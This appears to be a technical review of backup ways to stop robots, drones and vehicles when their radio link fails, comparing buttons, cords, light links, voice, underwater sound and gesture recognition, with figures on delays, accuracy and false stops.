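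A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It has reached the committee draft stage, at which national standards bodies comment on the text. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, plans to adopt it as DIN EN ISO 25785-1. The EU Machinery Regulation will start to apply about 16 months before that publication date, and until the standard is published, manufacturers will have no dedicated standard to rely on when they argue that their balancing robots are safe.

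Even then, the standard will not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and it will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A remotely driven humanoid at a public trade fair would be outside its scope for both reasons. A second part of the standard will cover how companies integrate these robots into a workplace.

Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators have approved the country's first six national standards for humanoids. These mostly concern performance. They take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. The robot must update its posture and joint readings at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20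 ms. These rates help it keep its balance, but meeting them does not show that it can stop safely in mid-step. A new international test standard for walking robots also focuses on performance, including on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026).

China may introduce mandatory rules for humanoid robots. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that they include standards for electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation concerns whether to start work on these standards, so binding requirements for stopping a humanoid will not take effect soon.

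## Choosing a channel that does not depend on the radio link

When the radio fails, a person may still be able to stop a machine by pressing a button on it, pulling a cord, letting go of a switch, blocking a light beam or shouting. The choice depends mainly on whether the channel carries a continuous or a one-off signal. A held switch, an intact cable and a steady light beam provide continuous signals, and the machine stops if the signal is interrupted. Shouts, gestures and button presses sent as messages are one-off signals. A failed microphone goes unnoticed because the machine keeps running, as it does whenever nobody shouts.

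A one-off channel therefore needs regular tests. If staff test a microphone weekly, a failure will go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. If a loudspeaker plays a test tone every minute, this drops to 30 seconds. However, the tone does not test whether the program would recognise a frightened person's voice.

Many channels use a continuous signal for only part of their path. An emergency stop button is usually wired into a live circuit, so a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button, but a press works only if the contacts open. The German sensor maker Leuze therefore calls for positive-opening contacts, which the button mechanically forces apart when pressed, even if they have stuck together.

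### Buttons and cords

A stop button on the machine needs only a short wire and acts within milliseconds, but the person pressing it needs a free hand and has to get close. The Japanese company Omron requires its LD-250 warehouse robot to have a button within 600 mm from every direction of approach, so that nobody has to reach across the moving robot. The two standard side buttons are too near the front to meet this requirement, so the customer has to add a third. Leuze recommends placing the button at a height of 0.6 to 1.7 m, which requires a post on a flat robot.

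Stop buttons on different robots can trigger different kinds of stop. According to Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, any of the four side buttons on the HD-1500 brakes the robot under control and then disconnects the motors (category 1). MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes an immediate power cut with spring-applied brakes (category 0) on another make of warehouse robot. In both cases, the button and the radio stop share only the last part of the path, such as the contactors and brakes.

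ISO 13850, as quoted by the switch maker IDEC, also calls for buttons at operator stations and wherever the risk assessment shows a need for them, for example at entrances. A button on a wall usually still depends on the radio to carry its command to a mobile robot.

A pull cord lets people trigger a stop anywhere along its length. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* explains that under American and Canadian standards the device must detect a slack or broken cord, so the cord's tension acts as a continuous signal. If the machine is mobile, a cord fixed to a building has the same problem as a wall button. A cable from the operator to the machine avoids that problem, but it limits the range and can snag.

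### Held switches and touch-sensitive skin

With a three-position switch, the operator also has to signal continuously, by holding the switch in its middle position. Omron fits one to the HD-1500's pendant. The switch suits demonstrations and manual driving, but an operator supervising several robots can't hold one for a whole shift.

A robot's surface can work in a similar way. Lam, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Intuitive Human–Robot Interaction through Embodied Gesture-Driven Control with Woven Tactile Skins*, wrapped a 10 by 14 cm fabric sensor around the last segment of a robot arm. Pressing the fabric squeezes its conductive threads together and changes their capacitance. A program recognises 14 touch gestures from these changes. The arm moves while the fingers stay on the fabric and stops when they lift. None of the 14 gestures is a stop command.

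A touch must last 100 ms before it counts, which filters out accidental contact. Smoothing the signal adds 100 ms, the program analyses a window of 150 ms, and the calculation takes 15 ms. If these delays add together, a new stop gesture would take about 365 ms to register, during which an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel about 9 cm. Lifting the fingers should be faster because it has no minimum touch time, but Lam and colleagues do not report how long the arm takes to stop.

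The researchers report nearly 100% recognition accuracy. However, they generated 1,000 variants of each recording before dividing the resulting 140,000 into training and validation sets. If the split was random, the validation set contained variants of recordings used in training, and the program may be less accurate with a new person's hands.

The skin also requires someone to touch a moving arm. If the arm pins that person against a wall, the contact continues, and the program might treat it as a command to keep moving. A three-position switch avoids this because squeezing it hard stops the machine. For an emergency, a skin that stops the arm at any firm contact would be simpler because it would not have to recognise gestures.

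### Light

An optical link sends data by varying a lamp's brightness too quickly for people to see, and a light sensor converts the changes back into a signal. Walls keep out light from the next hall, and a jammer would need a line of sight to the sensor. However, a pillar, a tall load or the operator's body can block the beam, which causes a false stop if the robot needs a continuous signal to keep running.

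*Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (Al-Turjman, Cacciagrano and colleagues, 2022) tested a light-based link for the handheld console of an industrial arm. The console sent infrared light to a receiver at a ceiling lamp, which was connected by cable to a computer standing in for the robot's controller. A message and its acknowledgement took 7.7 ms on average, and fewer than one in 10,000 exchanges took longer than 30 ms, the limit the researchers considered safe for controlling an arm.

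In factories, the link worked when the lamp was about 5 m from the console and up to 2 m to one side. A plexiglass screen raised the error rate by about 20% but did not break the link. No connection formed without a line of sight, although reflected light had been enough over short distances in the laboratory. Al-Turjman and colleagues concluded that light was reliable enough for a held switch at sites where Wi-Fi was not. They had only planned the separate channel for an emergency stop.

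Wi-Fi delays can be long in industrial plants. In a plant with welding equipment, *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) recorded a worst delay of more than 2.9 s on one channel and 0.37 s on another. Sending every message on both channels kept the delay below 62 ms. A second radio channel can therefore keep delays short, but it does not solve the problem of jamming.

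Later optical systems are faster. Bober, Ebmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *LiFi for Industry 4.0*, built a prototype that reserves time slots for each device so that none has to compete for the channel. None of the million packets in their main test took longer than 3.9 ms, though at higher packet rates some took up to 18 ms. The range was up to 6 m. They warn that the link cannot guarantee the same service as a cable, because moving objects block the light. They address this by serving each device from several lamps, but the delay test used only one.

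Process Online's *A high-speed, real-time optical data connection for industrial applications* (2026) reports a range of 10 m and a delay below 100 nanoseconds for a system from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPMS, which supplied the article's text. Such a short delay hardly matters for a stop, since a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers only 6 mm even in 4 ms.

Coverage is a bigger problem for mobile robots. In *Toward Hybrid COTS-based LiFi/WiFi Networks with QoS Requirements in Mobile Environments* (Ancillotti, Pescosolido and Passarella, 2025), a device under a lamp 3.15 m up lost the LiFi link about 1.35 m from the centre of the beam. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would cross that 2.7 m circle of coverage in 1.8 s. The device then switched to Wi-Fi, but with standard software its data rate stayed below 20 Mbit/s for several seconds. A stop signal needs far less data, so its interruption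 would be shorter. Computer&Automation's *Communication with visible light* also reports delay peaks when driverless vehicles switch between light and Wi-Fi. Besides these delays, falling back on Wi-Fi makes the stop depend on the radio link again.

A laser can deliver power along with commands, as *Set Phasers to Stun* (2025) demonstrates with mobile robots. If a robot had no battery, blocking the beam would also cut its power. However, the laser emits up to 10 W, and the experimenters wore goggles and kept everyone else out of the room.

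### Voice

A spoken stop command requires no free hand and no worn or carried equipment, which matters to someone who cannot move their arms. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) implements one for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. A cloud-based language model interprets ordinary requests, but a separate program on a local laptop listens for "stop" and sends the command directly to the arm's controller, so a network failure should not disable the stop.

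The arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 ms from the end of the word to the last joint movement. Saying the word adds perhaps 0.4 s. With only 20 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and the speakers were laboratory members, not wheelchair users.

The spoken emergency stop in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) is an example of what to avoid, because it relies on an online speech service and fails when the network does. The robot sends sound to the service in one-second pieces, so even when the network works, a command may wait up to a second before transmission begins. The recognition rate was 94%.

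Programs seem to recognise short, distinctive commands fairly well in noise. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a program tested with one speaker against restaurant-like noise recognised "stop robot" ten times out of ten, but "open tool" only seven times. Distance makes recognition harder because a shout of 88 decibels at 1 m drops to about 70 decibels at 8 m, which is no louder than a noisy hall. The robot's own motors are also much closer to its microphone.

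Releasing a stop by voice is a bad idea. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports that a program recognised "STOP" in all trials with three speakers, and that the stop stays active until the user says "OKAY". People say "okay" often and could release the stop by accident, so the release should require a button.

### A drone prototype with voice and gestures

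*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator control a drone by voice, gestures or on-screen buttons. A vision-language model interprets the gestures from video. The drone existed only in a simple simulation, and the paper reports no error rates or delays.

Speech recognition runs offline, but the recognizer gives its final result only after it detects silence, so someone who keeps shouting "stop" could delay the command. The recognizer also produces partial results while the person is speaking, and a designer could make the robot stop as soon as "stop" appears in one.

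The design also depends on radio, because the drone accepts manoeuvre commands only after the operator has sent it a pairing request over the existing communication link. If that link fails before pairing, neither voice nor gestures will work. A microphone beside the operator also needs a radio link to get commands to the drone, while one mounted on the drone picks up propeller noise.

Two one-off channels help only if either can trigger the stop. If the drone misses one voice command in ten and one gesture in ten, independently, it misses 1% of stops when either signal is enough and 19% when it requires both.

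### Sound under water

To reach an underwater vehicle, the operator lowers a sound transmitter into the water and sends a coded message. The message can travel several kilometres and takes about 0.7 s per kilometre. Layers of water at different temperatures can bend the sound away from the vehicle, and echoes or ship noise can garble the message.

The stop is normally a one-off signal. A heartbeat is possible, but its messages have to be infrequent. With a message every 10 s and a timeout of 60 s, a vehicle at 1.5 m/s could travel 90 m before it reacts. The acoustic channel does not need a radio antenna, but it may end at the same onboard computer as the radio channel. A separate acoustic release avoids this because it has its own receiver and battery. It drops the vehicle's ballast weight when it receives the right code.

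### Gestures read by radar

A radar sensor measures the distance, speed and direction of a moving hand, and it works in the dark. *Gesture-Based Robot Control Integrating Mm-wave Radar and Behavior Trees* (Song, Kianoush and colleagues, 2025) used one to control a robot arm with nine gestures. When a person drew an "S" in the air, the controller reduced the arm's speed to zero. This method of stopping leaves the power on, so it would not qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850.

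The classifier's accuracy was 93.7%, but its recall was 84.3%, so it missed about one gesture in six on average. Song and colleagues do not give the recall for the "S" in the text, nor the range or the time to stop. In two of their other tests, the "S" was the command to put down an object, so using it in an emergency would have made the arm move again.

In another of their tests, the robot responds more safely when the person stops gesturing. Each recognised gesture sets a speed, which falls smoothly to zero over a time T unless the person repeats the gesture. By their formula, the robot travels half the set speed times T after the last gesture, for example 25 cm at 0.5 m/s with a T of one second.

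Radar uses radio waves too, but at much higher frequencies than Wi-Fi, so ordinary Wi-Fi interference should not affect it. But one laptop ran the whole system, so the gesture would have no effect if the laptop crashed.

### The channels compared

| Channel | If the channel breaks | Range | Delay before the stop begins | Person needs | May share with the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the machine | Stops, if in a live circuit | Arm's reach | Milliseconds | A free hand, safe access | Contactors, brakes |
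| Cable or pull cord | Stops | Length of the cable | Milliseconds | A hand on the cord or control | Contactors; for a cord on a building, the radio itself |
| Held switch on a cable | Stops | Length of the cable | Milliseconds | A hand on the switch throughout | Contactors, brakes |
| Touch-sensitive skin | Stops, if missing data count as no contact | Contact | Probably 0.1 s or more | A hand on the moving arm | Control computer |
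| Steady light signal | Stops | About 5 to 10 m per lamp | Timeout, e.g. 0.3 s | A clear line of sight | Handset battery, control computer |
| Voice | Carries on | A few metres in noise | 0.2 s after the word | A voice | Control computer, sometimes the network |
| Underwater sound | Carries on, unless there is a heartbeat | Kilometres | 0.7 s per km, plus the message | A transmitter in the water | Onboard computer |
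| Radar-read gesture | Carries on, unless the person must repeat it | Not published | Not published | A free hand, a memorised gesture | Control computer |

### A warehouse robot whose button is out of reach

Suppose a robot drives down an aisle at 1.5 m/s, away from a worker 3 m behind it. The radio link has failed, and the robot keeps going because its software repeats an old command. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1.13 m to stop. Measurements in the table start when the worker decides to act and allow 0.5 s to grab a cord.

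| Action | Time until braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Walk after the robot at 1.6 m/s and press its button | 30 s | 46 m |
| Walk 5 m to a wall button | 3.4 s | 6.3 m |
| Pull a cord beside the aisle | 0.8 s | 2.3 m |
| Shout "stop" | 0.6 s | 2.0 m |

The worker could catch the robot in just over a second by running, but would then have to reach across a moving machine. A colleague further down the aisle could step in front of the robot's laser scanner, but this is a poor plan because scanners have blind spots and some robots suspend detection while docking, as the guard maker Axelent points out.

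Shouting gives the shortest distance, but only if the microphone works and the program recognises the word over the noise. The cord is the better choice for the main stop, provided its command can reach the robot without radio. Ceiling lamps could transmit a continuous "run" signal that ends when someone pulls the cord, and the robot would brake after 300 ms without the signal. The figures for the cord and the wall button include this timeout. Under the black-channel principle, only the devices at each end of the link would need a safety rating, not the lamps. The receiver must also cut the motors directly, because the robot's software has failed.

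With the 1.35 m radius that Ancillotti and colleagues measured, one lamp covers the full width of a 2 m aisle for about 1.8 m of its length, so a 30 m aisle needs 17 lamps. Covering every point twice, so that one broken lamp doesn't halt the robots, takes about 34. A higher ceiling may reduce the number because the beam spreads wider before it reaches the robot.

If that costs too much, the warehouse can limit the robot to 0.5 m/s with a speed monitor separate from its normal software, and put stop buttons within reach on every side. The worker can then catch up by walking in 2.7 s, and the robot stops after about 1.5 m. That is shorter than any distance in the table, but each trip takes three times as long.

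## Stopping a machine by gesture

A person can signal a machine by gesture when they have no handset and cannot get close enough to press a button. Divers can use neither radio nor speech under water, traffic officers have no connection to the cars at a junction, and a fire service can hardly give every firefighter a remote control. Many machines already carry a camera that could read hand signals. But a gesture is a one-off signal, so the machine keeps going if the camera misses it.

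### From camera image to stop command

The software usually works in five steps:

1. It finds a person or a hand in the camera image.
2. It locates points on the hand or body, such as fingertips, elbows and wrists.
3. It assigns the pose to a class, such as "stop" or "left", from the positions of these points.
4. It waits until several images (frames) give the same result.
5. It sends the command to the machine's controller.

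Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, built such a system, called IGATE, for an 87 g indoor drone. Google's MediaPipe software finds three coordinates for each of 21 points on the operator's hand, so the pose becomes a list of 63 numbers. A support vector machine, a program that learns boundaries between groups of examples, then assigns the list to one of seven commands, none of which is called stop: centre, left, right, up, down, forward and back.

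For arm signals, the software needs points on the whole body. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) uses 17 points to recognise the signals of Chinese traffic police. It measures each point from the middle of the torso and divides by the torso's size, so a distant officer produces much the same numbers as a near one. IGATE does not correct for the size of the hand in this way. Its classifier did better on a new recording when the hands appeared about as large as in the training images, although Salih and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

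People also make many hand shapes that aren't commands, such as when they scratch their heads. Software that can't reject these poses has to assign each one to some command. *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that compares each pose with 700 stored examples per gesture and rejects it if the match is too poor.

Nelson and colleagues' drone design ignores a gesture if the software's confidence is below a threshold, and it checks each manoeuvre against the terrain and other drones before carrying it out. It also limits a sideways movement to 1 m, so a misread gesture does little harm. These rules are sensible for movement, but a high threshold makes a stop less reliable, because the machine keeps moving if the software's confidence in a stop gesture is too low. The designer should therefore set a lower threshold for a stop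 than for any other command.

### Choosing a pose for "stop"

A stop pose must look different from every other command, even from far away. In *FR-GESTURE*, Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues (2026) developed 12 signals for directing a ground robot and refined them with experienced first responders. Seven people performed the signals 1 to 7 m from two cameras, in two indoor scenes and one outdoor scene, producing 3,312 images with depth measurements.

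| Command | Pose |
|---|---|
| Freeze (stop) | One fist at head level |
| OK to go | Both thumbs up at head level |
| Evacuate the area | Hands stretched out at head level, thumbs down |
| I need help | Both hands raised |
| Operation finished | Hands raised, palms crossed above the head |
| Emergency | Hands crossed at head or chest level |
| Move away from here | A spreading movement of the hands |
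| Come to me | Both hands pointing to the head |
| I lost connection | Both hands over the ears |
| Fetch a shovel, an axe or a gas mask | Miming the object |

"Freeze" is the only signal that clearly needs just one hand, which helps the software tell it apart and leaves the firefighter's other hand free. But a frightened person may raise both fists, and then only the thumbs distinguish "freeze" from "OK to go". If the software misread the pose, the robot would keep driving. In an image 640 pixels wide from a camera with a 60° field of view, a fist 9 cm across covers 50 pixels at 1 m but only 7 at 7 m, where a thumb 2 cm thick covers fewer than 2.

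People may also make the wrong signal by instinct. Someone who throws up both open hands to halt the robot has signalled "I need help", which makes the robot send a report to the command centre. "I lost connection" and "come to me" both put two hands to the head, so a firefighter whose radio has failed might call the robot over by accident. Foteinos and colleagues do not publish a score for each signal, so their results don't show how often such mix-ups happen.

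IGATE's classifier confused poses that differed by a single finger. "Left", "right" and "back" all use a closed fist, with the little finger extended for left, the thumb for right and neither for back. In flight, the classifier recognised "back" in only 34% of frames and read most of the others as left or right. MediaPipe often reported an extended little finger on a closed fist. A better classifier could hardly have corrected this, because the points it received from MediaPipe were already wrong.

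Divers' signals can also be mistaken for one another. Liu and colleagues measured how similar each pair of one-handed gestures looked and found that more similar pairs caused more mix-ups. A diver's hands can also form one signal while moving into position for another. Their robot surfaces and takes off at a two-handed signal, but it recognised this signal correctly in only one of nine attempts. In seven, it first detected the ordinary "surfacing" signal, a single thumbs-up, because one hand was in position before the other.

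A still pose is better than a movement because the person can hold it until the machine reacts. An alternative version of IGATE recognised "forward" and "back" from the hand growing or shrinking in the image. It detected the movement in only 9% of the time available, and when the hand returned to its starting position, the software often registered the opposite command. Using a wave as the stop signal would risk the same problem.

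People ask a driver to stop in several ways, including raising a hand overhead and extending an arm at chest level. *Gesture Matters* (2026) groups these gestures into a single "stop" class. A machine in a public place should stop for any of them, even if this causes more false stops, because members of the public will not have learned which signal its designer chose.

Users can learn a short list of gestures quickly. Liu and colleagues showed ten people without diving experience six gestures for five seconds each, and the participants reproduced 56 of 60 correctly. They were tested immediately afterwards and on dry land, so the result does not show what a diver would remember months later in an emergency.

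Marked gloves make the fingers easier to distinguish. In the recordings used for *DARE* (2020), a system for recognising divers' actions, the divers wore gloves with a different coloured stripe on each finger. Without them, even people had difficulty telling the gestures apart in dim water. But someone without the gloves may be unable to signal a stop.

One arm held straight up is a suitable stop pose for most machines, provided that no other command uses a raised hand. The software can recognise it from the shoulder, elbow and wrist, which are visible from farther away than fingers.

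### Why published accuracy is often too high

Many papers report that their software recognises more than 99% of gestures. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (Varga, 2026) disputes one such result, published in 2021 by Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi. They recorded six people making ten rescue signals to a drone, then trained their software on a random 90% of the data and tested it on the other 10%.

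Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. If software splits them randomly into training and test sets, nearly every test frame has a close copy in the training set. The test then measures how well the classifier recognizes gestures from the six people it was trained on, but a rescue drone has to recognize gestures from strangers. Varga's remedy is to put all of a person's frames in either the training set or the test set.

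Varga did not retrain the classifier, so he does not know how much its accuracy would drop. He points out that it scored slightly better on the test data than on the training data, which is unusual if the two are independent. He also asked three language models to judge the published curves, and all of them suspected a leak. Because his prompt asked specifically about leaks, their answers add little to the much stronger evidence from how the data were divided.

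FR-GESTURE provides the experiment that Varga's argument lacks. Foteinos and colleagues trained four image classifiers and tested them both ways. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of gestures it detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Image classifier | Random split | One unseen person |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.4% | 87.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.5% | 65.7% |
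| ResNeXt-50 | 90.9% | 39.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.1% | 52.2% |

The random split hides most of the difference between these classifiers. A team that relied on it might choose ResNeXt-50 over ResNet-50 and end up with the worst of the four for a new user. Even the lower scores may be too high, because the participants were students in ordinary clothes, whereas firefighters wear gloves, helmets and masks. The scores may instead be too low, because a single test person may be unusually difficult to recognise.

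### What the IGATE drone achieved in flight

Salih and colleagues tested one classifier in four increasingly realistic ways.

| Test | Correct frames | Correct held gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Random split within one recording session | 0.997 | – |
| Session left out of the training, average of four | 0.910 | – |
| Live video from the drone on the ground | 0.783 | 0.809 |
| Live video from the drone in flight | 0.850 | 0.905 |

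The score of 0.997 comes from the session with the plainest background. In that session, the score rose from 0.949 with 100 frames per gesture to 0.997 with 400, as one would expect if near-identical frames were inflating it. In the live tests, the operator made 42 gestures, holding each for six seconds. A gesture counted as correct if the classifier identified most of its frames correctly.

In the flight test, the computer worked out every command as usual but transmitted a speed of zero, because a six-second movement command would have carried the drone about 3.9 m across the room. The test therefore does not show how well the software recognizes a gesture while the drone is moving in response to one.

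All of these figures come from one operator, so results for anyone else would probably be lower. The figures of 0.783 and 0.850 also don't show that flying improves recognition. On the ground, the software tended to misclassify "right" as "back", and the researchers predicted in writing that this would happen again in the air. Instead, it recognized "right" almost perfectly and failed on "back". A ground test may therefore not reveal which gesture will fail in flight.

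IGATE responds to gestures only while it recognises the operator's face. On still photographs, the face check wrongly rejected the operator in 0.32% of cases. At the same setting, it rejected the operator in 7.3% of frames the drone sent in flight, probably because of compression, blur and changing light. The researchers had chosen a stricter setting to keep strangers out, which rejected the operator in 19.3% of flight frames.

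That figure already reflects a rule that once the check has accepted a face, it withdraws permission only after three poor matches in a row. Without this rule, the check would have refused 35.1% of the frames. With it, however, the check also accepted 5.6% of the frames that showed someone else, whereas the stricter comparison of single frames accepted none.

The check worked only at 0.5 to 1.5 m. In a test on the ground, it accepted 80 to 95% of frames in that range, 37% at 1.75 m and almost none at 2 m or more. An operator who backed away from a drone behaving strangely would lose control of it after two steps. Within the working range, the check establishes only that the operator is in view, so the drone may follow a bystander's gesture if that person's hand is also in the picture.

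A stop gesture should not have to pass a face check. If a refusal by the check lasted as long as the gesture, and refusals were independent of misread gestures, only 0.807 × 0.905 = 73% of commands would get through. The check would then raise the share of missed stops from 9.5% to 27%.

IGATE also includes a small language model, which writes a sentence about each decision for the log but has no access to the controls. Keeping it away from them was the right choice, because in one run it took 1.8 s on average to answer, while the drone needed a command every 0.1 s, and 11 of 199 requests timed out. It also reported a low battery at charges of up to 94%.

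### Why the gesture needed the radio too

The drone sends its video over a 2.4 GHz radio link to a PC, which finds the hand, recognizes the gesture and sends a command back. Stopping the drone by gesture therefore requires the radio to work in both directions, while an ordinary stop button on a handset requires only the link to the drone.

In a university building with many Wi-Fi access points, the drone delivered 21.8 frames a second on the ground without interruption. In flight in the same room, it delivered 8.4, and the link had to reconnect 48 times. Several commands timed out, including an emergency stop sent while the drone was in the air. A gesture would not have helped, because it would have depended on the same link. Salih and colleagues suggest that interference from the motors, the higher current and the turning antenna may have caused the problem, since these occur only in flight.

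A gesture channel is independent of the radio only if the machine processes the images itself and the command reaches the motors without passing through a remote server or ground station. Liu and colleagues show that a small computer is enough for the image processing. Their underwater robot carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, which finds a hand and classifies the gesture in 24 ms. An 87 g drone can hardly carry such a board, but a larger drone, a warehouse truck or a humanoid can.

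### Divers' signals

Liu and colleagues built an underwater robot that responds to seven gestures. The most important is "hold", which makes the robot keep its position, because a gesture may be the only quick way to stop a robot under water. Two divers tested the signal in a swimming pool, and the researchers also gestured in the air in front of a laboratory tank holding the robot. The robot recognised 86 of 93 "hold" signals, or 92.5%, but neither place had the murky water and poor light of a real dive.

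"Hold" also unlocks the other commands. The diver then has five seconds to make one more gesture, which the robot carries out. In a replay of the recordings without this lock, the robot would have carried out an unintended command in 35% of the pauses between tasks, mostly because of hand movements between poses. With the lock, this fell to 8%, but the share of intended commands that the robot missed rose from 13% to 30%.

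This is a reasonable trade-off for movement commands. The stop command needs no unlocking and overrides everything else. The diver makes the "tracking" hand signal continuously while the robot follows a target, and the robot stops following three seconds after it last recognised the signal. The diver can therefore also end the task by no longer making the signal, even if the robot has missed the "hold".

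*Robust Gesture-Based Communication for Underwater Human-Robot Interaction* (Gomez Chavez, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a different safeguard for longer instructions. Divers combine gestures into sentences, the software rejects any sentence that breaks the grammar, and an underwater tablet shows the diver what it has understood. The diver can abort the mission at any time. A grammar check suits instructions such as a search pattern, but a stop should be a single gesture that is valid by itself.

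### Traffic officers and driverless cars

A police officer's hand signal overrides traffic lights, and a driverless car has to recognise it even from an unfamiliar officer. Li and colleagues trained their software on videos of eight Chinese police signals and of officers giving no signal. It classified 93.3% of the test samples correctly, but "stop" had the lowest F1 score. The software recognised 91.0% of the "stop" samples, and 19% of the samples it labelled "stop" were something else.

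Nearly all of the missed "stop" samples were classified as "no command". Li and colleagues present this as better than mistaking "stop" for "go forward", which they penalised during training. The difference is small if the light is green, because a car that detects no command from the officer will follow the light and drive on.

Many of these errors occur while the officer's arms are still moving, so the software may just be late. Across all signals, it gave the correct command an average of 0.15 s after a change, excluding video processing time. In 1.2% of cases it still had not done so after ten readings, which take 2.7 s, long enough for a car at 30 km/h to travel 22 m. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on another recogniser, which took about 0.6 s to decide and was right almost 97% of the time. That recogniser was tested under controlled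 conditions, and Tandon and colleagues consider it unclear how well such software works in smoke or bad weather, or when the officer is partly hidden.

Training data can also make the software slow to respond. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) criticises a collection of 21 videos, some filmed indoors, in which people imitate police signals. The labels in the collection begin some time after each gesture does, so software trained on them learns to respond late.

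There is little evidence from the road. Waymo (2024) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed in closed-course tests that Waymo's cars can recognise officers' instructions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company nevertheless recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The remedy is a software update.

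On 20 November 2026, the day of the recall, a Waymo car drove into a police scene in Phoenix. According to the company's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the car stopped when an officer stepped in front of it and signalled it to stop. This is weak evidence that the car recognized the gesture, since it should stop for anyone standing in its way. The officer had to call Waymo's support staff to get the car out of the scene.

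### Missed stops and second tries

IGATE recognized 90.5% of held gestures, so it misses about one command in ten. That miss rate is barely within the SIL 1 range, and because the test included only 42 gestures, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 22%. The diver robot missed 7.5% of its "hold" signals. These rates are averages over easy and difficult gestures and conditions, so a given person in a given place may do much better or much worse.

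The IGATE figure is also based on a lenient time window. A gesture counts as recognised if most frames over six seconds were classified correctly, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 9 m in that time.

Whatever made the first gesture fail is usually still there on the second try. The sun may still be behind the person, a glove may still hide the fingers, or the hand may still be outside the camera's view. Two tries in a row are therefore likely to fail more often than the 0.9% expected if each try failed independently 9.5% of the time.

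Suppose that in 5% of situations the software cannot recognise the gesture at all, and that in the rest it misses 4.7% of tries at random. The first try then fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.047 = 9.5% of cases, the same as before. Two tries both fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.047² = 5.2% of cases, and ten tries all fail in still about 5%.

A second try helps more if the person changes something, for example by stepping closer, turning towards the camera or using the other arm. Switching to a button or a shout is better still, because backlight affects neither. People need to know this in advance, since the natural reaction is to repeat the same gesture more vigorously, and a fast-moving hand blurs in the image.

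### False stops and the cost of confirmation

At 20 frames a second, a camera delivers 72,000 frames an hour. If the software wrongly detects a stop signal in one frame out of 10,000, and the machine reacts each time, it makes about seven false stops an hour, or 58 in an eight-hour shift. To reduce that to one per shift, the software could make only one such error in 576,000 frames.

A test that contains only gestures cannot reveal this problem, and FR-GESTURE has no images of people who are not signalling. To find it, a designer needs hours of video of such people carrying boxes, pointing and adjusting their helmets.

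The usual remedy for such errors is to require the same result in several frames. But errors in successive frames are not independent. A person who scratches their head keeps the hand there for a while, so the software makes the same mistake in frame after frame. If errors were independent, two matching frames would be enough, because two errors in a row would occur only about once in 58 days of continuous operation.

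The table assumes that false detections come in runs of five frames on average, with the overall rate still at one false frame in 10,000. It also assumes that the software recognises a real stop signal in 85% of frames, as IGATE did for its commands in flight, and that misses are independent from one frame to the next. The formula used for lost heartbeat messages then gives the average wait.

| Matching frames in a row | Average time to confirm | Travel at 1.5 m/s | One false stop every |
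|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.09 m | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 0.21 s | 0.31 m | 65 minutes |
| 6 | 0.55 s | 0.83 m | 2.1 hours |
| 10 | 1.36 s | 2.0 m | 5.2 hours |

The delay grows faster than the number of frames required because a single missed frame restarts the count. When ten matching frames in a row are required, the robot travels 2 m before it begins to brake and still makes one or two false stops per shift. A rule that tolerates a gap, such as five matches among the last six frames, confirms the gesture sooner than one that requires six in a row, but causes a few more false stops.

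Liu and colleagues tested a minimum gesture duration for their "surfacing" command, which the robot often detected by mistake. When they required the gesture to last 0.3 s, the share of other tasks in which the robot wrongly triggered surfacing fell from 17.5% to 3.2%. The response took 0.39 s longer on average, and the robot missed two of the 24 genuine signals it had previously obeyed. Requiring 0.4 s did not reduce false triggers further and caused more missed signals. They chose 0.3 s using the same recordings they used to measure these results, so the benefit may be smaller with new divers.

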